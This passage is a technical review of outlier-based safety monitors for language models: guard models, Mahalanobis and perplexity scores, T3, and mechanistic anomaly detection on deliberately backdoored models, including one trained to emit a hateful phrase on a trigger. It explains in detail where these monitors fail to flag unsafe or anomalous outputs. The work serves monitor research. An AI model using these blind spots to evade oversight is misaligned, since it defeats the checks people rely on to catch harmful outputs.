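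The benefit also depends on the threshold. In a separate comparison, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by 12 points at a 2% false positive rate, but by only 1.2 points (from 33.7% to 34.9%) at a 0.5% rate. The 1% figures in that comparison differ slightly from those above, so the exact gains are uncertain. The distance might add very little at the stricter thresholds that a monitor needs when unsafe outputs are rare.

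### Where the distance helps

Feng and colleagues plotted the leading principal components of activations from a larger guard model, built on Qwen2.5-32B, to see why the distance helped with some failures more than others. Familiar conversations fell mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay near the same line, so they did not look especially unusual. Insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception lay farther from it, and recall for these failures rose most in relative terms.

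However, those gains were small in absolute terms. With this larger model, recall rose from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code, while it rose from 32.0% to 54.2% on jailbreaks. Lying off the line helps, but evidently it seldom pushes a conversation over the threshold.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the model's activations lose distinctions that did not matter in its training. *Position*, a paper on classifiers as outlier detectors, argues that this has no simple fix. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other, because its training did not require it to recognise other objects. In MOOD, the guard model's activations still worked better than those of the original language model, so training on safe and unsafe text did not erase all signs that text is unfamiliar.

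### Perplexity and short anomalies

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If a text has T tokens, its perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on safe conversations and used its average perplexity per token as the outlier score. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. The score needs no reference vectors, covariance matrix or neighbour search.

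An outlier score takes little extra computation only if the word probabilities it uses are already available. Feng and colleagues' version requires a second model to process the whole conversation, which takes about as much computation as running the guard model. A monitor could instead reuse the probabilities that the deployed model computes while writing its answer. But the deployed model chose the words in that answer because it gave them high probability, so the score might miss failures that the model is likely to produce.

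Averaging dilutes short anomalies in perplexity, as it does in activations. Suppose the tokens of ordinary text have an average negative log-probability of 2, and the averages of 500-token conversations have a standard deviation of 0.3. If ten tokens in a conversation have a value of 10 instead of 2, its average rises by only 0.16, about half a standard deviation. If half of the tokens have a value of 3 instead, the average rises by 0.5, or 1.7 standard deviations, so the conversation stands out more even though none of its tokens is very surprising.

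Feng and colleagues observed the same pattern. Flattery made many tokens in the sycophantic answers somewhat unexpected, and perplexity raised recall on them by almost nine points. In the pizza conversation, only a few tokens were unexpected. Perplexity even reduced recall on both kinds of tool deception, because high scores on other conversations raise the threshold and the deceptive ones don't stand out. One possible remedy is to score short stretches separately and keep the highest value, as Kramár and colleagues do with their probes.

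Which score works better depends on the test. Hofmann and colleagues compared several scores on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using its training data as the reference set. The unusual texts came from five sources, including Twitter, clinical records and the forum 4chan. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 77.6%, compared with 67.8% for the Mahalanobis distance and 65.3% for the k-nearest-neighbour score. On 4chan posts, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 35.3%, so it usually ranked them as more ordinary than the reference text. AP-OOD, the method that learns which tokens to emphasise, reached 88.0% on those posts and 86.7% on average.

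### A larger guard model or broader training

An outlier score is most useful if it improves detection more than the same effort put into the guard model would. The smallest Qwen2.5 guard model, with 1.5 billion parameters, has an average recall of 29.3%. Adding both outlier scores raised this to 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model with 32 billion parameters. Computing perplexity requires a second model, but the two models together still have less than a tenth as many parameters as the large guard model.

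This result did not hold for Gemma 2. The best combination with 2 billion parameters averaged 34.8%, while a plain guard model averaged 38.8% with 9 billion parameters and 40.4% with 27 billion. Even for Qwen2.5, the small combination detected fewer controlling conversations than the larger plain guard model (74.2% against 86.3%), though it detected more scheming (43.3% against 24.8%).

Broader training data often improved recall more than adding an outlier score did. For each of the seven kinds of failure, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the other six and tested it on the one left out. With Gemma 2 9B, this raised recall on scheming from 37.1% to 81.6% and on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 40.7%. Average recall over the seven kinds was 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the original guard model combined with the Mahalanobis distance. That combination did better only on jailbreaks,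 with 64.7% against 61.2%.

Part of this improvement comes from similarities between the test sets. For example, training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on missing tools to 28.4%. The benefit of diversity itself was inconsistent, and recall on insecure code was only 1.9% after training on all six other kinds. Feng and colleagues therefore advise against relying on broader training alone. Their comparison does not show how much an outlier score would add to a broadly trained guard model, which is closer to what a large developer would deploy.

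### Unusual but harmless conversations

The false positive rate of 1% applies only to safe conversations like those in the training data. Feng and colleagues tested unfamiliar harmless conversations by translating safe ones into Swahili and keeping the threshold unchanged.

| Monitor | Average detection recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
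| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The guard model flagged none of these conversations, so the distance term caused the alarms. The sum cannot separate unfamiliar harmless conversations from unfamiliar harmful ones if the guard model gives both low scores.

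*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* makes the related argument that monitors for neural networks in critical systems should be judged by whether they reject incorrect predictions, not by whether they detect unfamiliar inputs. Under that standard, flagging a correct answer in Swahili is an error even though the answer is unusual.

Feng and colleagues reply that developers can easily correct such errors. A reviewer checks some of the flagged conversations, confirms that they are harmless and adds them to the reference set. Adding only 20 Swahili examples lowered the false positive rate for Swahili to 7.6% without reducing average recall.

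Just 20 examples among 40,000 can have a large effect because they increase the variance in the direction that separates Swahili from English, and the distance gives that direction less weight as a result. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the reference set and differs from the rest by a common shift. However large the shift is, it can add at most (1 − p)/p to the group's average squared distance, which is about 2,000 for the Swahili examples. If Swahili conversations otherwise vary like English ones, a typical one would then have a distance of at most about 78 in 4,096 dimensions. This is within the range of 50 to 100 that Feng and colleagues report.

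The correction still leaves a rate of 7.6%, more than seven times the rate for familiar text, and a developer has to repeat it for every harmless group that turns up. The added examples also make harmful Swahili conversations look less unusual. The unchanged recall does not rule this out, because none of the seven failure sets consists of harmful Swahili conversations. If a reviewer mistakenly added 20 examples of an attack, the same effect would hide later copies.

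### Trust The Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, go further and replace the guard model with an outlier score. They fit their method, T3, only to safe text, using about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations. It has four steps:

1. Convert each text into three embeddings, using three different embedding models, and scale every vector to length 1.
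2. Draw a ball around each reference text that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Draw a ball around each new text that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new texts.
3. For each embedding model, record whether the new text lies in any reference ball, how many reference balls contain it, what share of the reference texts lies in its own ball, and whether that ball contains any reference text at all.
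4. Combine the resulting twelve numbers into one outlier score.

For the last step, they tried a mixture of Gaussian distributions and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the safe examples. Both can describe several groups of ordinary text, unlike the single Gaussian behind the Mahalanobis distance in MOOD.

The table compares the support vector machine version with the best of the other methods on each test. Lower rates are better. Perspective is a commercial service that rates toxicity, and PolyGuard and Llama Guard are guard models.

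| Test | T3 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective) |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective) |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective) |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% (Llama Guard) |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard) |
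| XSTest | 87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective) |

Ganguly and colleagues highlight a 37-fold improvement over the best other method on OffensEval, but they calculate it from the 75.2% rate of DuoGuard, another guard model. Compared with Perspective, the improvement is about 26-fold on OffensEval and threefold on Davidson. Some guard models get a rate of 100% because they output only a few fixed values. If such a model labels less than the required share of harmful prompts "unsafe", the only lower threshold flags everything.

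### What the reported rates measure

Ganguly and colleagues define these rates as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. The reported numbers fit the reverse definition better, which is the share of harmful prompts missed when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones. In one test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the reported rate was 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In another with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, the rate was 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500.

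If the reverse definition applies throughout, T3 detects 98% of the offensive tweets at a 5% false positive rate, but only about 55% of the attacks in JailbreakBench and 12% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. The two studies' results would still not be directly comparable, because MOOD uses a stricter false positive rate of 1%.

The choice of test data matters more. The safe prompts in most of T3's tests came from the same collections as its reference set, while the harmful texts came from elsewhere, such as Twitter. A score could do well by distinguishing tweets from other text, whether or not the tweets were harmful. The same problem affects the tests in other languages. T3's AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages of one benchmark, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that it detects harm in any language. But these tests included no matching harmless texts in each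 language, so a monitor that flagged every Swahili conversation would also detect all the harmful ones.

Two tests drew safe and harmful text from the same source, with very different results. One used pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had preferred one answer to the other, and T3 and all the other methods performed no better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to profanity among the preferred answers, which made the two groups nearly identical. The other test, OR-Bench, contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. With 3,500 of the harmless prompts as the reference set, T3 had an AUROC of 0.934. This supports Feng and colleagues' proposal to include harmless but unusual cases in the reference data.

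T3's tests also focus on prompts and single texts, whereas MOOD's tests use whole conversations. Tint points out in *PROOD* that detectors that read only the prompt miss evidence in the answer. For example, a question about spark plugs is harmless, and the sycophancy appears only in the answer.

### One harmful output among many ordinary ones

Two of T3's four measurements depend on the other new texts and work only when harmful texts arrive in groups. In a group of similar attacks, each attack's nearest neighbours among the new texts are other attacks. The ball around each attack is therefore small and contains few or no reference texts, which marks the attack as unusual.

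A single attack among ordinary outputs has no other attacks near it, so its ball has to reach ordinary outputs, and the reference texts are on average just as close as those. With n new texts, the expected share of reference texts inside the ball is k/n, the same value that Ganguly and colleagues derive for a harmless text. These two measurements then give no information about whether the output is unusual, however far it lies from all the others.

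The other two measurements still work for isolated attacks, but they are much weaker on their own. In four tests, the reported rates were 0.1% to 1.6% with all four measurements and 21% to 35% with only these two. If unsafe outputs make up 0.01% of traffic, most batches contain at most one, so the two-measurement results better indicate how T3 would perform.

### Running cost and approximation

Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into the serving engine vLLM and used it to check each answer about every 20 tokens. The checks increased the time to answer 500 prompts by 1.5%, from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds, and the time for 5,000 prompts by 6.0%. Part of the checking ran while the graphics processor would otherwise have been idle.

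The deployed model in this test, OPT-125M, has only 125 million parameters. The three embedding models together have about 12 times as many, so they account for most of the computation. Each check also rereads the answer from the beginning, so 25 checks of a 500-token answer read 6,500 tokens in total. This takes more multiplications than an 8-billion-parameter model needs to generate the answer. Graphics processors read text much more efficiently than they generate it, so the delay would be shorter than expected from these numbers, but a busy server might have little idle time for the extra work. Scoring only finished answers took 60 to 156 milliseconds for batches of 8 to 64 texts, compared with 256 to 374 milliseconds for PolyGuard.

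Neither study compared an exact outlier score with an approximate version of the same score. Feng and colleagues tested different activations and ways of combining tokens, but did not measure the effect of keeping fewer components or ignoring correlations. Ganguly and colleagues used exact neighbour search in two of the methods they compared with T3 because they believed it would work better than approximate search, but they did not test this.

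At T3's scale, approximate neighbour search would save almost no computation. Comparing one text with 40,000 reference texts, using three 1,024-dimensional embeddings per text, takes about 120 million multiplications, while computing the embeddings of a 500-token text takes hundreds of billions. Approximation would save more in a monitor that reuses the deployed model's activations and compares them with millions of reference examples.

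## Where an exact score also fails

A monitor that uses an approximate outlier score can fail because the approximation ranks outputs differently from the exact score. More computation corrects that error, but it does not help if the exact score itself ranks harmful outputs no higher than harmless ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this second error is inherent in scores based on a network's features, because they treat a large distance as if it meant the input came from a different source. Larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch.

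In tests on two specially trained language models, the exact Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect on arithmetic questions, but on one of the models it was close to chance on every other subject. More elaborate scores failed on the same subjects. In other tests, exact scores ranked toxic prompts as more ordinary than harmless ones.

### How the two errors combine

Suppose the exact scores of ordinary and harmful outputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and the approximation adds independent random error. If the approximate score has a correlation of ρ with the exact one among ordinary outputs, the gap between the two groups shrinks by the factor ρ, measured in units of the spread. This gives

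AUROC of the approximate score = Φ( ρ × Φ⁻¹(AUROC of the exact score) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution below z.

| AUROC of the exact score | Approximation with ρ = 0.9 | Approximation with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

A poor approximation does the most damage when the exact score is good. If the exact score is close to chance, there is almost no accuracy to lose, and if it is below chance, random error improves it by moving the ranking closer to chance. Errors that aren't random can help more, as with the samples of 20 examples that detected outliers better than the full dataset did. On MOOD's weakest test sets, most of the error comes from the exact score itself, since Feng and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance exactly and still caught only 1.8% of the insecure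 code.

### Models with two ways of answering

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured the second error in experiments on mechanistic anomaly detection. This approach, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, aims to detect when a model reaches an answer in an unusual way, even if the answer looks normal. A detector learns the model's typical activations on trusted cases and flags cases where the activations differ.

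In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer as well as they could when the prompt named a character like Alice. When it named a character like Bob, the models were trained to follow a faulty rule that sometimes gives the right answer. The detector has to pick out the Bob cases without having seen any.

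In an older version with only the names Alice and Bob, detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.95, but they could do this by recognising the name. The new version has 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data contain only Alice-like cases, with four of the names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test data contain both kinds of case, with twelve other names of each kind and questions from the hardest quarter. Normal test cases are therefore also somewhat unfamiliar, so the detector must not flag a case just for being unfamiliar.

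The first results, on Mistral, were encouraging. EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations and 0.846 for the local outlier factor. The best result, 0.936, came from a score related to Dong and colleagues' score for groups of outliers. This related score also used the unlabelled test cases, which included many anomalies that followed the same rule. When only one output in 10,000 is unsafe, a monitor has no such group to use.

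The results on Llama were much worse outside arithmetic. The table gives the AUROC for each dataset, with the scores from different layers combined. The last two columns show the more elaborate methods described below. The NLI task is to decide whether one statement follows from another, and SciQ contains science questions.

| Dataset | Mistral, local outlier factor | Llama, local outlier factor | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, Mahalanobis after a flow | Llama, new autoencoder features |
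|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 0.915 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.491 | 0.475 | 0.481 |
| City hemispheres | 0.846 | 0.583 | 0.517 | 0.491 | 0.501 |
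| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 | 0.541 | 0.553 | 0.454 |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.532 | 0.542 | 0.496 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.365 | 0.340 | 0.455 |

Part of the drop occurred because Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on hemispheres, NLI and SciQ, so there was no anomaly to detect. Excluding those three datasets raises the average for the Mahalanobis distance from 0.741 to 0.857. But Llama did learn the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors were close to chance on those too. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

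A shift in ordinary cases can also make a detector less reliable. In SciQ, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" for the easy trusted questions and "false" for the hard test questions. Normal test cases therefore usually had a different answer from the trusted data, which may be why several scores fell below 0.5. The populations dataset had a similar shift, but the local outlier factor still reached 0.987 on it with Mistral, so such a shift does not always ruin detection.

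Even a detector that succeeds at flagging anomalies may not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. On Mistral, Johnston and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.828 for the Mahalanobis distance on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer, and 0.790 where it gives a wrong one. The distance evidently responds to the unusual context whether or not the answer is wrong. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do this, but a monitor that used the distance to catch wrong answers would also flag many correct ones.

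### What a finer score adds

The Mahalanobis distance describes ordinary activations with a single mean and covariance matrix, so a more flexible description might do better. EleutherAI tried two. One was a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a reversible transformation of the activations into a simple, known distribution. The other was the list of active features from a sparse autoencoder, and one score based on it counted the active features that had never been active on trusted cases.

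Neither the flow nor the count of new features improved on the plain Mahalanobis distance. On Llama, the distance averaged 0.741 on raw activations and 0.737 after the flow, and the count of new features also averaged 0.737. The flow's probability density averaged only 0.581. EleutherAI suggests that the fine-tuning or the prompts had shifted the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. The finer scores can also take more computation. An autoencoder with 16,384 features, the size in Chen and colleagues' study, takes about 67 million multiplications per vector of 4,096 coordinates, four times as many as the Mahalanobis distance.

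Johnston and colleagues compared the AUROC of different detectors across datasets and layers. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the count of new features, so these detectors succeeded and failed on the same datasets. They may still have ranked individual outputs differently, because two scores can reach the same AUROC while missing different cases.

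The results depended mainly on how far apart the model's activations were for the two kinds of character. Johnston and colleagues measure this by dividing the squared distance between the two average activations by the total variance of all coordinates:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ)

No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Calculations for the isotropic Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions give similar limits. An S of 0.01 adds about 41 to a squared Mahalanobis distance that has a standard deviation of about 90, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. An S of 0.1 adds about 420 and gives an AUROC above 0.99.

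A developer cannot calculate S without examples of the anomaly. The variance of the model's output scores can be calculated without them, but EleutherAI found that it explained only 21% of the variation in S.

An outlier score computed from other information can work where one computed from activations fails. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attributions, which estimate how much each part of the network affects the final answer. However, the average AUROCs over all datasets were almost equal, and simply combining both kinds of information did not improve detection.

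Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report a larger gain. They trained Gemma 2 2B to reply with a hateful phrase whenever the user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554 on this task, or 0.581 when they divided each vector by its length. Their score reached 0.982. To compute it, they make many slight changes to the model's parameters and record how the loss on the model's answer varies. The answer gets a high outlier score if the loss on trusted examples does not vary in a similar way.

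This score requires gradient computations and many runs of the model, so Keenan and colleagues propose using it only on cases selected by an activation score that takes less compute. That would not have worked well here because, assuming Gaussian scores, a first stage with an AUROC of 0.554 that selects 10% of traffic would catch only about 14% of the anomalies.

Before building a finer score, a developer can test the exact Mahalanobis distance on a few known examples of the failures that matter. If its AUROC is near 0.5, a more flexible description of the same activations will probably not help. If it is near 1, as on arithmetic, a rough approximation may be enough. The approximation's accuracy matters more when the AUROC falls between these values. On Mistral, for example, using only the leading principal components lowered the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796.

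### When the ranking is backwards

A score with an AUROC of 0.5 ranks the two groups no better than chance, and one with an AUROC well below 0.5 tends to rank them in the wrong order. Saghir found both results in tests with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model.

The main score in these tests is a Mahalanobis distance on nine features that describe how the activations change from layer to layer, such as the average similarity between successive layers. The table compares this distance with the k-nearest-neighbour score on the last layer and with perplexity. For all three, a higher score is supposed to indicate an outlier.

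| Texts to detect | Mahalanobis distance on layer changes | k-nearest-neighbour score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 0.410 | 0.336 | 0.591 |
| Hate speech | 0.398 | 0.530 | 0.556 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.847 | 0.684 | 0.760 |
| Spam | 0.867 | 0.925 | 0.298 |
| Sports news among world news | 0.751 | 0.924 | 0.539 |

The Mahalanobis distance is backwards (its AUROC is below 0.5) on toxic prompts and hate speech, and perplexity is backwards on spam. The distance's reversals are fairly small but persistent. On held-out texts from the same sources, its AUROC was 0.457 for toxic prompts, which is within the margin of error of chance, and 0.444 for hate speech. On Civil Comments, a separate collection of online comments, it was 0.467 (95% interval 0.447 to 0.488). The k-nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.302 on the held-out toxic prompts. On six datasets of new topics or unfamiliar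 requests, neither the Mahalanobis distance nor the k-nearest-neighbour score was backwards.

The nine features do contain useful information. A classifier trained on them with labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.669 on toxic prompts and 0.709 on hate speech. The distance loses this information because it combines two effects. If the features are rescaled and decorrelated so that ordinary texts have variance 1 in each direction, the average squared distance of any group is

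δ² + v₁ + … + v₉

where δ is the distance of the group's centre from the ordinary mean and vᵢ is the group's variance in direction i. For ordinary texts the sum is 9. In the reversed cases, the harmful texts have a more distant centre but a tighter spread. For example, a group with δ = 1 and variances of 0.8 has an average of only 8.2. With Gaussian data, the distance would then have an AUROC of about 0.45, while a classifier that knew the direction of the shift would reach 0.77.

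The right direction for the score depends on the task, so reversing it for every task is not a solution. Doing so would lower the AUROC on spam from 0.867 to 0.133. An earlier version of Saghir's paper reported an AUROC of 0.590 for toxic prompts and 0.602 for hate speech, which are the figures in the table subtracted from 1. Choosing the better direction for each task raises the average AUROC over the four kinds of harmful text from 0.63 to 0.73, but a developer needs labelled outliers to make that choice.

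Saghir also tested a correction that uses only ordinary texts. It estimates how common each distance is among them and flags rare distances, whether large or small. The AUROC rose from 0.406 to 0.494 on hate speech and from 0.468 to 0.502 on Civil Comments, so the reversal disappeared but the score still did no better than chance. The AUROC fell from 0.748 to 0.666 on jailbreaks and from 0.831 to 0.691 on spam.

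Approximation can also push a working score below chance. On the held-out jailbreaks, ignoring the correlations between the nine features lowered the AUROC from about 0.66 to 0.42, though this comparison used only 18 texts of each kind. In the larger first set, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.63 but stayed above chance.

Setting the threshold on harmless examples does not reveal whether harmful outputs tend to score lower than harmless ones. If the exact score has an AUROC of 0.40 and both groups have the same spread, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless outputs flags about 0.4% of harmful ones. Calibration on ordinary traffic also gives no guarantee against a source that adapts its outputs to the score.

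### Text length

Differences in length can make a poor score look good. Jailbreaks in Saghir's data were about three times as long as the harmless prompts, and counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.874 on jailbreaks and 0.919 on spam. To remove this effect, Saghir sorted the texts into ten groups by length and kept equal numbers of harmless and harmful texts in each. All the AUROC figures in the previous table come from matched texts.

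After matching, two published detectors based on attention weights fell to averages of 0.491 and 0.511. Attention weights show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, and their range of possible values grows with the number of tokens. The confidence scores of WildGuard, a guard model, fell from 0.80 to 0.54.

Length does not explain the reversals. Hate speech and ordinary tweets were about equally long before matching, and on Civil Comments length alone had an AUROC of 0.501. Varying the number of length groups from 5 to 20 changed the AUROC by at most 0.021. However, matching limits what the results cover, since it kept only 43% of the effective sample for jailbreaks and 30% for spam.

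These are the lengths of texts the model read, and Saghir did not score any answers the model wrote. Answer length could still distort a monitor's scores, for example if refusals are short and harmful answers are long. A developer can check by measuring how well token count alone separates the two groups, and then comparing scores only among answers of similar length.

### Why low density does not define an anomaly

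Many outlier scores estimate probability density, which is probability per unit of volume. The Mahalanobis distance does this by assuming a Gaussian distribution, and a large distance from a point to its nearest neighbours indicates that the density around it is low. Using density to find anomalies seems sound because anomalies are rare and so should lie where density is low.

Nalisnick and colleagues reported a well-known counterexample in 2019. They trained deep generative models, which estimate the density of images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs. The models assigned higher likelihood to images from SVHN, a collection of house number photographs, than to CIFAR-10 images.

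Researchers offered various explanations, among them inaccurate density estimates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem remains even if the estimates are perfect, because density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. If a reversible function f changes the coordinates, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

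where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching a region lowers its density and compressing it raises it, although the data contain the same information as before.

Suppose a bank's payments have a median of $100 and the natural logarithms of the amounts follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. Only 2.3% of payments are below $13.50. The density at $13.50 is 13.5% of the density at $100 when amounts are measured in logarithms, but the two densities are equal when amounts are measured in dollars. A density score would therefore flag a $13.50 payment as fairly unusual on the log scale and score it the same as the median payment on the dollar scale.

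Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of coordinates can produce almost any assignment of positive densities to points, including one that ranks every outlier as more ordinary than every normal point. One such change makes the density the same everywhere. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a related example with rare signal events among ordinary background events. After the change of coordinates, the background has no low-density region in which to search for the signal.

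The problem can also arise without a deliberately chosen transformation. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image in which one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. The range of black shades has 1,000 times the volume of the white range, so black and white pixels have the same density. About one pixel in 10,000 is a particular shade of dark grey, which has a tenth of that density. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but a density score flags only the dark grey ones.

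A monitor's coordinates also depend on the choice of layer, how the monitor combines the tokens and whether it normalises the vectors. Applying the same reversible linear transformation to all vectors doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, but language models also apply nonlinear transformations between layers. An output can therefore be an outlier at one layer and ordinary at the next.

In high dimensions, an exact score can also miss outliers near the mean. In the isotropic Gaussian cloud with 4,096 dimensions, density is highest at the mean, but ordinary points lie about 64 away from it. A vector at the mean is about 90 standard deviations below the typical distance, as far below it as the vector of length 128 is above it, yet the Mahalanobis distance ranks it as the most ordinary point. A typicality test corrects this by flagging unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones,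 much like Saghir's correction. But Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality also depends on the coordinates. A change of coordinates can swap the positions of an ordinary point and an outlier, even if the data follow a standard Gaussian distribution before and after the change.

Dividing by a second density removes the dependence on coordinates:

s(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Here p is the density of ordinary outputs and q is the density of anomalies. Stretching the coordinates changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. A classifier trained on examples of harm estimates this kind of ratio, but without such examples the developer has to guess q.

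Johnston and colleagues estimated q from the unlabelled mixture of normal and anomalous test cases. On Mistral, the resulting ratio had an average AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance in the same paper. In live traffic with one unsafe output in 10,000, q estimated this way would reflect almost only ordinary outputs, and the ratio would be little help in identifying the unsafe ones.
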